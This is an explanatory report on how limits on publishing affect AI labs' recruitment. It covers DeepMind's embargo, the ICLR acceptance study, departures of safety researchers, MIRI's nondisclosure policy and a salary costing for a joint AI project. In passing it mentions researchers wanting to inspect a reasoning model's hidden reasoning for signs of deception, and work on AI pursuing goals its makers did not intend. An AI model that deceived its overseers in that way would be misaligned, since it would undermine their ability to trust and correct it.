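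Zeki's data contain one hint that the embargo mattered. Specialists in language models and in systems that combine text with images, whom the embargo affected most, made up 19.2% of those who left DeepMind in the past year but only 15.6% of those who joined. The laboratory gained people in robotics and in machine learning for science. The embargo could have caused this pattern, but so could higher offers from competitors, who pay most for language-model specialists.

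### Why leavers could choose closed laboratories

Sixty per cent of the researchers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which are unlikely choices for people who left in order to publish. OpenAI had kept the main details of its models secret since GPT-4. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field, although it publishes a good deal of safety research. Meta was the most open of the three for years but tightened its rules in 2025.

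These moves count against the idea that most leavers were looking for openness, but they do not show that the embargo was harmless. Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 at an open DeepMind and would need 20% more to give up publishing. A closed competitor offers her $580,000, and she stays because she would want at least $600,000. If DeepMind then becomes as closed as the competitor, she leaves for the higher salary. She would truthfully say that she left for the money, although she would have stayed if DeepMind had remained open.

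DeepMind may therefore have lost staff by giving up an advantage over richer competitors. Asking leavers for their reasons would miss this effect, and so would counting where they went. A better test would be to compare DeepMind researchers whose papers fell under the embargo with colleagues who were equally in demand elsewhere but could still publish. Nobody appears to have done this.

### LeCun and the laboratories that promise openness

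Yann LeCun of Meta is a clearer case of a researcher who cared about publishing, though he too had other reasons to leave. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded Facebook's AI laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 and ran it as an open research group. When Apple changed its policy in 2016, he told Business Insider, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, that an employer who forbids scientists to discuss their work will "basically ruin their career". He was competing with Apple for staff, so this view suited his interests.

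In October 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had added another round of review before FAIR could publish, and that LeCun had talked about resigning as chief scientist partly for that reason. The next month he announced he was leaving to start a company. By then Meta had reorganised its AI work around large language models, which LeCun had long argued would not lead to human-level intelligence. It had also made him report to a much younger executive, Alexandr Wang, and cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR. The publication review was probably one of several grievances.

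LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has told recruits and investors that it will publish papers and release much of its code. Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati started in February 2025, also promised at its launch to publish papers and code often. Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, has promised to release its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Releasing weights lets outsiders use a model, but it is not the same as letting staff publish what they like.

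Such promises show that founders still think openness will attract researchers. They don't show how many researchers it attracts, because the same companies also offer shares that might become very valuable. Openness alone doesn't keep people either. In January 2026 two of Thinking Machines' co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI, which is larger and more secretive.

### What an accepted paper does for its author

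Individual departures always have several causes, which are hard to separate. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) gets around part of this problem by studying about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR releases rejected papers and referees' scores as well as accepted papers. Acceptance is close to chance for papers with middling scores, so some people are rejected although their work is about as good as that of others who get in.

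Miserocchi and colleagues compared the careers of accepted and rejected authors after the decision. They gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in referees' scores, age, education and previous jobs. They looked at who moved to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft. An accepted paper raised the chance of such a move by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. Without the weighting, the average increase was 2.4 points. For students and postdocs it reached 9.4 points after three years, while for established academics it stayed at about 2.

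The method assumes that similar authors would otherwise have had similar careers. Accepted papers still had slightly higher average scores after the weighting, so the match was imperfect. The study is a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, and its six companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. But the effect is large, given how few people in the sample moved to these companies.

The result probably understates what a researcher loses under a publication ban. ICLR puts rejected papers online, so employers could read the work of both groups, and the difference between them comes from the conference's approval and the attention that goes with it. A scientist whose employer forbids publication gets neither, and outsiders cannot read her work.

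Miserocchi and colleagues also followed computer scientists after they moved. Five years later, those who had joined one of the six companies published about 57% fewer papers a year than expected from the record of people who had taken tenure-track university posts. Their AI papers fell by about 46% and their other papers by about 65%. Miserocchi and colleagues make a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the public literature loses roughly 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year as a result. Those who joined companies had been publishing at a rapidly rising rate before they moved, perhaps because they hoped to attract an offer, and this could make the later fall look larger than it was.

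Their data end in 2023 and the comparison needs five years of records after each move, so everyone in it must have moved by 2018. At that time Google, Facebook and Microsoft had a reputation for openness. The fall in publishing therefore can't come from DeepMind's embargo or Meta's extra review. It may reflect earlier vetoes, or people may have had less time and less reason to write papers once promotion no longer depended on them. Either way, thousands of researchers joined companies where they went on to publish much less, though perhaps reluctantly and in return for high pay. The companies' influence did not shrink in proportion, since movers became more likely to write AI papers in the top tenth for citations.

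### Publication as an aid to poaching

The ICLR result is good for authors but not always for their employers. Students who publish were going to look for a job anyway, but a company that notices an employee's paper may hire her away. Among researchers at companies outside the big six, Miserocchi and colleagues found that publishing an AI paper was associated with a 1.5-point increase in the chance of moving to one of the six within a year, double the usual rate of about 1.5%. Publishing may not be the cause, since ambitious people may both publish more and move more. The ICLR comparison for authors at these companies shows an effect in the same direction, but less precisely.

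The six companies seem to lose less. Their researchers who published an AI paper were no more likely to leave the group than those who didn't. But this comparison counts a move from Google to Meta as staying, so it would miss most of the poaching among the six. Researchers who published were more likely to move to a university, at about 0.9% a year compared with 0.6% for those who didn't. A publication record makes it easier for a scientist to return to academia, which may be one reason she is willing to take a company job.

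An employer can weigh the savings on pay from letting researchers publish against the cost of losing more of them. Suppose a company has 100 researchers who earn $300,000 each and would want 15% more, the lower of Stern's main estimates, to work without publishing. Letting them publish then saves $4.5 million a year. If all of them publish and 1.5 more leave each year as a result, the company comes out ahead unless each departure costs it more than $3 million. Most employees cost less than that to replace, but the loss is greater when someone who knows how to train a frontier model takes that knowledge to a competitor. Both inputs are uncertain, since the 15% comes from biologists and the 1.5 from companies outside the top group, but the comparison helps to explain why laboratories became more secretive as individual researchers became more valuable.

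Google's experience with the transformer shows how much a company can lose by publishing. The 2017 paper that introduced the design had eight authors, and all of them had left Google by 2023, several to start competitors. One of them, Shazeer, returned in 2024 through a deal with his start-up that reportedly cost Google $2.7 billion, then left for OpenAI two years later. Google lost both the researchers and exclusive use of their idea, although the design might not have improved so quickly if outsiders hadn't been able to work on it.

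Secrecy only partly protects an employer from poaching. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired at least eight researchers from OpenAI, which had published little about its leading models for two years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had drawn up a list of the people he wanted. AI researchers at the top companies have often studied or worked together, so a recruiter can ask one of them who did the important work. A ban on papers probably hides junior researchers better, because they are less well known. The ICLR evidence suggests that they also benefit most from a publication.

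## Do AI safety researchers choose employers by their publication rules?

Some do. A few have left frontier labs partly over limits on what they could publish or say, and at least one arranged an exemption from a secrecy rule before taking a job. Many others have joined organisations that keep much of their work secret, usually to get closer to the strongest models or because they think some findings are too dangerous to release. No survey or choice study appears to have measured how much publication rules alone matter to this group. The evidence is indirect and comes from employers' stated rules, the explanations of people who left, the hiring record of one very secretive institute, and the jobs trainees take.

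### Why they might want more openness

An AI company can profit from capability research without releasing it, but safety research loses much of its value if it stays secret, because an accident at any developer could harm everyone. Suppose five companies each have a 2% risk of a serious accident in a year, and one of them invents a test that would halve the risk. If the inventor keeps the test secret, the chance that at least one of the five has an accident falls only from 9.6% to 8.7%. If all five use the test, the chance falls to 4.9%. A researcher who went into safety work to prevent accidents therefore has a reason to publish apart from her career.

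A safety researcher doesn't always need a journal to share a safety test. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, partly to share safety knowledge. But private sharing leaves out university researchers and developers who don't belong to the group, and some of those developers may need the test most.

Publication also lets outsiders check a company's claim that its model is safe. The company has a financial interest in that claim, so its word alone is weak evidence, and a safety researcher who wants people to believe her results has to show how she got them. Concern about financial interests is stronger in policy research. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, wrote when he left in 2024 that people were right to question policy ideas from industry for this reason.

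Some safety researchers also want to be able to warn the public. In June 2024 a group of current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for that right. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* repeats the New York Times's account of their claim that OpenAI had used "hardball tactics" to keep workers quiet, including agreements not to criticise the company. A researcher who wants to be able to warn the public might accept a long embargo on her papers but refuse a contract that stopped her from saying a model was dangerous.

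### Why many accept secrecy

Safety researchers are also more likely than most scientists to think some results should stay secret. A paper that explains how to get past a model's safeguards helps attackers, and a better understanding of how models work may help others build more powerful ones. Conjecture, a London company set up to work on AI safety, published its internal policy on "infohazards", information that could do harm if it spread. The company conceded that secrecy can hurt productivity but argued that organisations experimenting on large models must be extremely cautious about speeding up the field.

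A company can even attract safety researchers by withholding its capability research. Evan Hubinger, who works on whether AI systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend, moved to Anthropic in January 2023. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, Hubinger (2023) called it "really impressive" that the company had done a lot of capability work without publishing it. He saw this as a sign of good faith because the company had given something up by doing so. He still thought that Anthropic's capability work did harm by increasing competition. A researcher with these views might accept lower pay to work where capability results stay secret, so her price of publishing would be negative for capability papers. She could still put a high price on publishing her safety results.

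Hubinger moved mainly for access to current models, which he thought would improve both his theoretical and experimental work. Outsiders can learn a lot from models whose weights are public, but they can't watch a company train its newest one.

The strength of a safety team may also depend on how well its company protects it from commercial pressure. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes the researcher Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and described himself as "relatively well-insulated" there. He said the company still had room then for people whose research had no obvious commercial use, but he suspected that staying insulated had since become harder. His account concerns the freedom to choose topics as well as the freedom to publish, and the two are as hard to separate here as they were for Stern's biologists.

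### What employers publish and withhold

The main employers of safety researchers have all commented publicly on what they release. The table lists their stated policies and visible practice.

| Employer | Publishes | Withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Studies of how models work inside and how they misbehave; reports on its tests of new models | Most capability research |
| OpenAI | Reports on its tests of new models; some safety and policy studies | Training details; the full written reasoning of its reasoning models |
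| Google DeepMind | Safety papers and its framework for managing severe risks | "Strategic" generative AI papers, for six months or longer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Selected test results, research papers and free testing software | Details of some tests; companies' confidential information; findings that affect security |

Anthropic's position is the easiest for a candidate to understand, because its stated rule separates capability work from safety work. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its 2018 charter. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, but it expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The distinction has been less clear in practice. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Outside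 safety researchers wanted to study that reasoning for signs of deception.

At Google DeepMind, safety papers can be hard to separate from commercial ones. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported on the company's embargo and cited a current employee who said DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation. A person close to the matter denied that DeepMind blocks papers on security weaknesses and said it publishes them under a disclosure policy. Such policies usually give the affected company time to fix the problem. In the same week DeepMind released a long paper on its approach to the safety of advanced AI. So a researcher there could expect to publish general work on safety methods, but perhaps not a finding that embarrassed her employer or started a quarrel with a competitor.

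The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models, has different reasons for secrecy. It said in 2024 that it would keep details of its methods confidential because developers might otherwise game the tests. Its staff often see models before release, on terms agreed with the companies, and as civil servants they are covered by the Official Secrets Acts. The institute has still recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gained early access to several companies' models and some influence over government, which neither a university nor a single company could offer them.

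These rules are fairly weak evidence about what researchers want. They show what employers think they can offer, and a candidate can read them before she applies. But she can learn little from them about how often managers stop papers, which is probably what she most wants to know. Companies can also become stricter without changing their public statements, and OpenAI has rewritten its internal rules more than once.

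Rules on speaking are separate from rules on papers. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists reported this, the company said it would not take the shares. In July 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses. Since January 2026 a California law has protected employees of large AI developers whose job is to assess the gravest risks. It covers them if they report those risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but does not give them a right to publish.

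### What people said when they left

Brundage has given the clearest account of leaving over limits on publication. After more than six years at OpenAI, he was advising its leaders on how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Fortune (2024) reported that he left to continue his work with fewer constraints. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he said that OpenAI's output was now reviewed from so many angles that he struggled to publish on every subject he cared about. He thought it reasonable for companies to limit publication and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

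Brundage gave two other reasons for leaving OpenAI: he wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased, and he had already told its executives and board much of what he thought they should do. He wrote that it was hard to say which reason mattered most. He still recommended working at OpenAI to many people, and thought policy research was more likely than technical safety work to be better done outside the company. He later founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. His case supports the view that publication limits can push out someone who writes about regulation, but it gives less reason to expect the same of someone who tests models.

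A member of his team who left soon afterwards gave a different reason. OpenAI had disbanded the team, and she could not see where she would continue her work there. She was glad that the company had supported unusual policy research for as long as it did.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who studied AI's effects on the economy, left OpenAI in 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarizes a WIRED article whose sources said the company had grown more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. OpenAI replied that its economists help the public understand how AI is changing the economy, including where disruption may arise. Cunningham complained in an internal message that reached the press through other people, so his case is weaker evidence than Brundage's signed explanation. He is also not a safety researcher in the usual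 sense, although he too wanted to report bad news about his employer's product.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, risked the largest sum for the freedom to speak. He resigned in April 2024 because, he said, he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders to handle advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that the New York Times valued at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI let him keep them after the reports about its contracts. His choice is unusual because it had a price, which he expected to pay. But he risked the money for the right to criticise a former employer, which other people may value more or less than the right to publish papers.

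Several well-known departures had little to do with publication. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, said in May 2024 that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He then joined Anthropic, which also withholds capability research.

These statements show that limits on publishing and speaking matter a great deal to some people, but not how common such people are. Someone who cares about public debate is more likely to write an essay about leaving, while a researcher who is content with secrecy has no reason to announce it. People who turned down jobs with such limits also rarely explain why.

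### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is the most informative single case because it adopted a strict secrecy rule, predicted that the rule would make hiring harder, and then published its hiring figures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky soon decided that such AI could be disastrous, and the institute worked on how to make it safe from about 2003, according to a later MIRI strategy update.

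In November 2018, MIRI's *2018 Update* announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. This was the opposite of CERN's rule, which is to publish results unless there is a reason to wait. It was also stricter than an embargo, because it set no date for release.

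Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, favoured long delays before publication, partly because he could not tell in advance whether a discovery would help people build more powerful AI. The institute was trying to find basic concepts for understanding AI systems and their goals, and he compared these to two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and if MIRI's ideas were like that, it should publish them as widely as possible. Probability theory doesn't by itself let a computer recognise a cat, but it helped people invent the machine learning that does, and publishing ideas of this kind might do harm. Nobody could know for years which kind an idea was.

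Soares's argument depended on how soon advanced AI would arrive. If companies were already close to building it, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence them, and publishing would be less risky. Researchers at MIRI disagreed about the timing, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if advanced AI was near.

He also thought secrecy made his colleagues more productive. Some had been avoiding ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Strict publication rules can therefore attract some researchers, but these reports came from people who already worked at MIRI and broadly shared its fears.

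In the same announcement, MIRI said it expected "a harder time attracting and evaluating new researchers", because it would have fewer chances to work with people on trial before hiring them. It also expected less outside criticism and more trouble raising money. Soares called these drawbacks substantial and said the institute would work hard to offset the damage to recruitment.

MIRI offset the loss mainly by meeting candidates in person. It ran workshops of four and a half days for computer scientists, paid all their expenses, and usually chose its recruits and trial staff from those who attended. It held eight of these workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. It also lowered some of its formal requirements, seeking strong programmers without asking for a PhD, a background in machine learning or research experience. MIRI had thus moved, perhaps without intending to, towards programmers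 without research careers, who have less reason to miss publishing.

MIRI's hiring figures look respectable. At the end of 2017, before the policy, it aimed to hire around ten research staff in two years. Its *2018 in Review* (2019) reported three hires and gave six to eight as the most likely total. In December, MIRI (2019) reported eight hires, with a ninth due in February, which would bring the research team to 20. Most of the eight arrived after MIRI announced the policy. It then planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

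Secrecy did not stop MIRI from hiring, and the institute came close to its target. It may still have lost good candidates, since it set the target before it adopted the policy and nobody knows how many people it would have hired without the policy. The institute's recruiter had separately hoped to hire around ten engineers in the year after November 2018 and hired about five. He said that MIRI had become more selective about technical skill and slower to make offers because it liked to try people out first. He did not mention secrecy, but a recruiter may never hear from the people a policy puts off.

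Hubinger's arrival in 2019 is the best evidence that the rule mattered to a particular candidate. He wrote in *What I’ll be doing at MIRI* that his own research would "remain public by default", as he had discussed with the institute beforehand. He believed that making advanced AI safe would take the work of an entire field and so required sharing results, but he would hold back anything he thought posed a meaningful risk. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) attributes to Soares a comment under the post saying that research should be public if everyone involved thought it obviously safe. Soares wanted the policy to remove pressure to publish too early, not to overrule researchers who had thought the matter through.

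MIRI hired Hubinger by giving him most of the freedom he would have had at a university. MIRI gave up little by doing this, because his research was separate from its secret projects. His choice also shows that a strict general rule may deter fewer candidates than its wording suggests, if exceptions are easy to get and candidates know they can ask.

In late 2019 Soares said that MIRI's secret research had progressed more slowly than he expected. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main work. He was unsure whether to blame how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Some staff left as the institute changed direction. In its strategy update after 2023, MIRI expected to put policy and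 public communication ahead of research, and some of its leaders doubted that anyone would solve the technical problem in time.

Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes of the failure. It could have contributed, since outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, but the problem may simply have been too hard for a small team. One MIRI employee, commenting for himself on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, wrote that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced "(essentially) nothing", though he still thought it had been the right bet. He considered the institute's older work on the theory of agents, much of it public, a clear success. The more open work did better by his account, but the two projects differed in subject and staff as well as in secrecy.

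Outsiders can't settle the question, because they haven't seen most of the research. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, called MIRI's secrecy understandable but complained that in some areas nobody really knew what it had tried or how it had failed. Other researchers may therefore have repeated its mistakes. Secrecy about failed ideas hurt the field, and the fear of helping capability research was a weaker reason for it, since failed ideas were presumably less dangerous than successful ones.

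MIRI's experience may not apply to a larger laboratory. MIRI hired fewer than ten researchers in two years, mostly from a small community that already shared its worries and often knew its staff. It also depended on a few funders who trusted it without seeing much of its work. One foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave it $4.38 million in 2020, more than two-thirds of the roughly $6.4 million it reported receiving before December. A joint project that needed hundreds of researchers would have to recruit many people who did not know its managers.

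### Where trainees go

Training programmes offer evidence about a larger group. MATS, one of the biggest, pairs newcomers to safety research with mentors, many of them from frontier labs. In 2024 it surveyed people who had attended its first four programmes. Of the 72 who answered, 49% were working or interning on making AI systems behave as intended or keeping them under control, 29% were doing such research independently, and about 1% were working on AI capabilities.

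The trainees doing independent research had almost complete freedom to publish, but many of them may have been waiting for a job offer. The survey reached fewer than half of the trainees, and the successful ones may have been more likely to reply. Its headline results also don't separate employers that restrict publication from those that don't, so they can't show whether trainees avoided the restrictive ones.

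MATS graduates have joined closed laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as the UK AI Security Institute and smaller non-profits that publish most of their work. Google DeepMind's main safety team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. This growth came before the press reported the company's stricter publication rules, so it does not show how the team fared under them. Safety jobs at well-known laboratories generally attract far more applicants than there are places. Such a laboratory can fill its posts under almost any publication rule, and the rule would mainly affect the quality and motives of the people it hires.

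Training may make secrecy easier for safety researchers to accept. Trainees usually study public models and write up their work, so many have a paper or a long technical post to show before they apply for a job. Anthropic runs a similar fellowship in which researchers use mostly public tools and aim to produce a paper. The fellows gain a public record, and the company can assess them before giving them access to its secrets. This resembles the postdoctoral scheme at Los Alamos that begins with open research. Joining a closed team does less harm to a researcher's career if she already has a public record, but that record doesn't make up for the loss if she wanted other developers to use her results.

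### What nobody has asked

The closest surveys did not ask whether publication rules affect researchers' choice of employer. Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority wanted safety research to have higher priority and thought that institutions should review work for possible harms before publication. Many AI researchers therefore accept pre-publication review in principle, but most respondents were not safety specialists. Researchers who approve of such review might also still turn down a job where the reviewer works for a company with something to hide.

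Sauermann and Roach found that young scientists who cared about contributing to society wanted more extra pay to give up publishing. If this holds for safety researchers, many of whom chose the field for that reason, they should typically want more extra pay than other AI researchers to give up publishing results they think the world needs. They should want less than others to give up publishing results they consider dangerous, and might even accept lower pay to work where such results are withheld. The departures and Hubinger's two moves fit this prediction, but they involve so few people that almost any pattern could have appeared by chance.

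Closed organisations can hire safety researchers, as MIRI and the frontier labs have done. But publication rules change the decisions of at least some good researchers. Brundage cited them when he left, and Hubinger arranged his exemption before he joined. Judging by what Hubinger and Leike said, access to strong models, computing power and an employer's commitment to safety seem to matter at least as much for many. This indirect evidence doesn't show what percentage of salary researchers would give up for the freedom to publish, or even whether people like Brundage make up a twentieth of the field or a third.

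A choice experiment could answer this question by offering safety researchers pairs of imaginary jobs, as Sauermann and Roach did with PhD candidates, and independently varying the salary, access to unreleased models and publication rules. The rules would have to cover capability papers, safety papers and public warnings separately, because a researcher may want to keep one kind of result secret and release another, and a single question about "publishing" would average those preferences. The field is small enough that a few hundred respondents would make up a good share of it.

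## What would restricted publication cost a joint AI project in recruiting?

No experiment has measured how much extra pay AI researchers would want for giving up publication, so an estimate for a joint AI project has to rely on figures from other fields. Based on those figures, a laboratory with 500 researchers earning $400,000 each might pay about $36 million more a year if it banned publication, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A ban would probably do more harm by deterring some of the best candidates and most university researchers, and the harm would depend on how much rival employers let their staff publish.

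### Publication terms in the proposals

The written plans for a joint AI project range from near-total secrecy to a general promise of openness. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They could be imprisoned for breaking their non-disclosure agreements, and non-compete clauses would keep them from joining similar AI projects after they left. Managers would vet research before sharing it with other researchers, including those from member states.

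*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, would make secrecy the exception. It divides research programmes into two security tiers. Lower-tier programmes would mostly run through partner universities and companies. Upper-tier programmes, whose findings could have military or criminal uses, would almost always stay in-house, with very little outside collaboration. Hiding information without a clear security reason could get a programme shut down. The project would at first release its models openly, then license them to selected firms as the risks grew, and keep the most dangerous ones on its own servers.

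A scientist's freedom to publish would presumably depend on her tier. The leadership would assign the tier only after a prospective programme director had spent three months refining and defending her plan, so she would have to commit before knowing how secret the work would be. Programmes would last five to seven years, with the main release of technology at the end. An upper-tier researcher could plausibly go that long without publishing a paper. Petropoulos and colleagues may see this as a smaller loss than a young academic would, because they list universities' emphasis on publication metrics among the obstacles to ambitious AI research.

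The philosopher Will MacAskill drafts a treaty for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note he calls work in progress. He models it on Intelsat, the organisation that several governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Releasing a model's weights would take a two-thirds majority, and the organisation would own all the intellectual property. The draft has no clause on publishing research. Because the project would contract the work out to one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, many of its researchers might keep the publication rules they already have, with an added layer of government security.

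European governments have gone furthest toward a joint AI project. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be a non-profit laboratory that does research "based on open science" and helps keep AI talent in Europe. The laboratory is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

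EFAI's founders have not yet turned the promise into terms a candidate could rely on. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the launch document sets no licences for publishing results, models or weights. The founders also hope that researchers will start companies from some of the results, but have not explained how this fits with open science. A researcher who plans a company may want to patent an invention before anyone publishes it, so EFAI could end up with a publication delay like the one in ITER's treaty.

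In October 2026 CERN began a smaller AI project of its own, signing a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to build Flare, a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. CERN's chief information officer said the resulting capabilities would "be shared", according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. The partners can promise this at little risk because a model that identifies particles has little use outside physics. CERN's founders could likewise promise openness at little risk because they had left reactors out of its work.

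### Misuse, theft and rivalry between members

The case for secrecy is strongest where a paper would directly help someone do harm or build a more dangerous system. Hausenloy and colleagues give an example from safety research, in which MAGIC might look for ways to get the same ability out of a smaller model, because smaller models should be easier to understand and control. If it published the technique, other developers could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable. A rule that treated all safety papers as harmless would allow such a result to be published.

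A ban on papers does less to prevent the theft of models. Forethought's draft treaty would require models to be secure against theft, even by a state's cyberattack, because a country that took the weights might build on them carelessly. But a researcher can describe an experiment without sharing the model's weights. Guards, encryption and limits on who may copy files protect a model whether or not its makers publish papers about it.

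Papers do give away methods that can be worth a lot of money. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project that the most expensive training run in 2028 will cost about $6.6 billion. A published method that cut this by a tenth would save each rival training at that scale $660 million. If the project could keep such a method secret from rivals for even a year, its members could think $36 million in extra salaries well spent. But few papers contain anything so valuable, and rivals often find the same idea on their own.

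Members may also distrust each other. MacAskill worries that the United States might take over the project's computers once AGI had been built. He would split the encrypted weights among the founding members and give each of them a switch to shut the computers down. He also counts the number of countries involved as a security weakness compared with a purely American project. These are good reasons to control the weights tightly, but less clearly reasons to restrict papers, since openness can reassure members who distrust each other, as it does at SESAME.

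### An illustrative costing

As a simplified illustration, suppose that a joint project wants to hire 500 researchers at $400,000 a year. It finds 1,000 suitable people, and $400,000 is the least each would accept if free to publish. Suppose also that the extra pay they would want for giving up publishing matches the survey figures for science and engineering PhD candidates, so 24% would want none and the median is 18% of salary.

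If the project bans publication and keeps the salary at $400,000, only about 240 of the 1,000 accept. If it also raises the salary by 18%, to $472,000, about 500 accept. The raise adds $72,000 a year per person, or $36 million in total, to a payroll that would otherwise have been $200 million.

The posts are then full, but the project can no longer choose among candidates. An open project would have had two candidates for every post and could have hired the better half, while the closed one has to take everyone who accepts. Even if ability is unrelated to how much candidates value publishing, only about 250 of the closed project's 500 recruits would be people the open project would have picked. To regain a choice of candidates, the closed project would have to raise pay further or search a larger pool.

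The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Candidates who accept $400,000 | Extra pay a year for 500 staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | $36 million |
| Median price is 15% | 240 | $30 million |
| Median price is 31% | 240 | $62 million |
| Project wants half of the 100 ablest and pays everyone alike | 240 | $72 million |
| All would have joined an open project for $350,000 | about 450 | $6.5 million |
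| Half would otherwise work for equally closed employers | 620 | none |
| All would otherwise work for equally closed employers | 1,000 | none |

The 15% and 31% prices are Stern's two main estimates for biologists. Given his margin of error for the larger one, the bill could be anywhere from $10 million to $126 million. It could be lower still if researchers want a fixed sum instead of a share of salary. In Stern's survey, 18% of salary came to about $11,000 per person. At that amount, the bill would be less than $6 million, before adjusting for inflation.

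The row on the ablest candidates assumes that half of the best 100 would need at least 36% more to give up publishing, twice the median for the whole group. Sauermann and Roach found that abler scientists wanted more, but no study gives the 36% figure, which is just a round doubling of the median. Managers who could recognise these people and pay them separately would need to give 36% more to 50 of them and 18% more to 450 others, which would cost $39.6 million. A project with a single pay scale would have to give everyone 36% more, which would cost $72 million. International organisations usually pay by grade, with limited room for exceptions, so the higher figure may be closer for them.

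Restricting publication costs less, however, if candidates would have accepted lower pay than they are offered. The basic example assumes that nobody would have joined for a dollar less than $400,000, which is rarely true of people who accept a job. Suppose instead that every candidate would have joined an open project for $350,000. Each is then offered $50,000 more than she needs, and she will accept a ban if her price is below about 14%. If prices between zero and 18% are evenly spread, the project keeps roughly 450 people, and a raise of $13,000 each would bring the number to 500. An employer that pays generously for other reasons may therefore hardly notice the cost of secrecy.

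The extra $36 million in pay would be about 0.3% of spending at the institution Petropoulos and colleagues propose, which they estimate would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. EFAI's private partners have promised €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year, and according to Libnanews part of this is computing time and engineering help. The extra pay would take roughly a fifth of the yearly amount, and the whole payroll in the example would take roughly all of it. A laboratory with EFAI's budget can't afford to make up for a publication ban with higher pay, which may be one reason EFAI's founders promised open science.

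Some projects could not raise salaries even if they had the money. Member governments may be unwilling to pay a researcher several times what a minister earns, and Petropoulos and colleagues describe hiring rules as a problem in existing EU institutions. If the project in the example can't raise pay, it stays at 240 researchers and secrecy leaves the other posts empty.

### If rival employers are closed too

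A candidate compares the project with her best alternative. If she already works at a company that doesn't let her publish, she gives up no freedom to publish by moving to a joint project with the same rule. All 1,000 candidates in the last row of the table therefore accept at the original salary.

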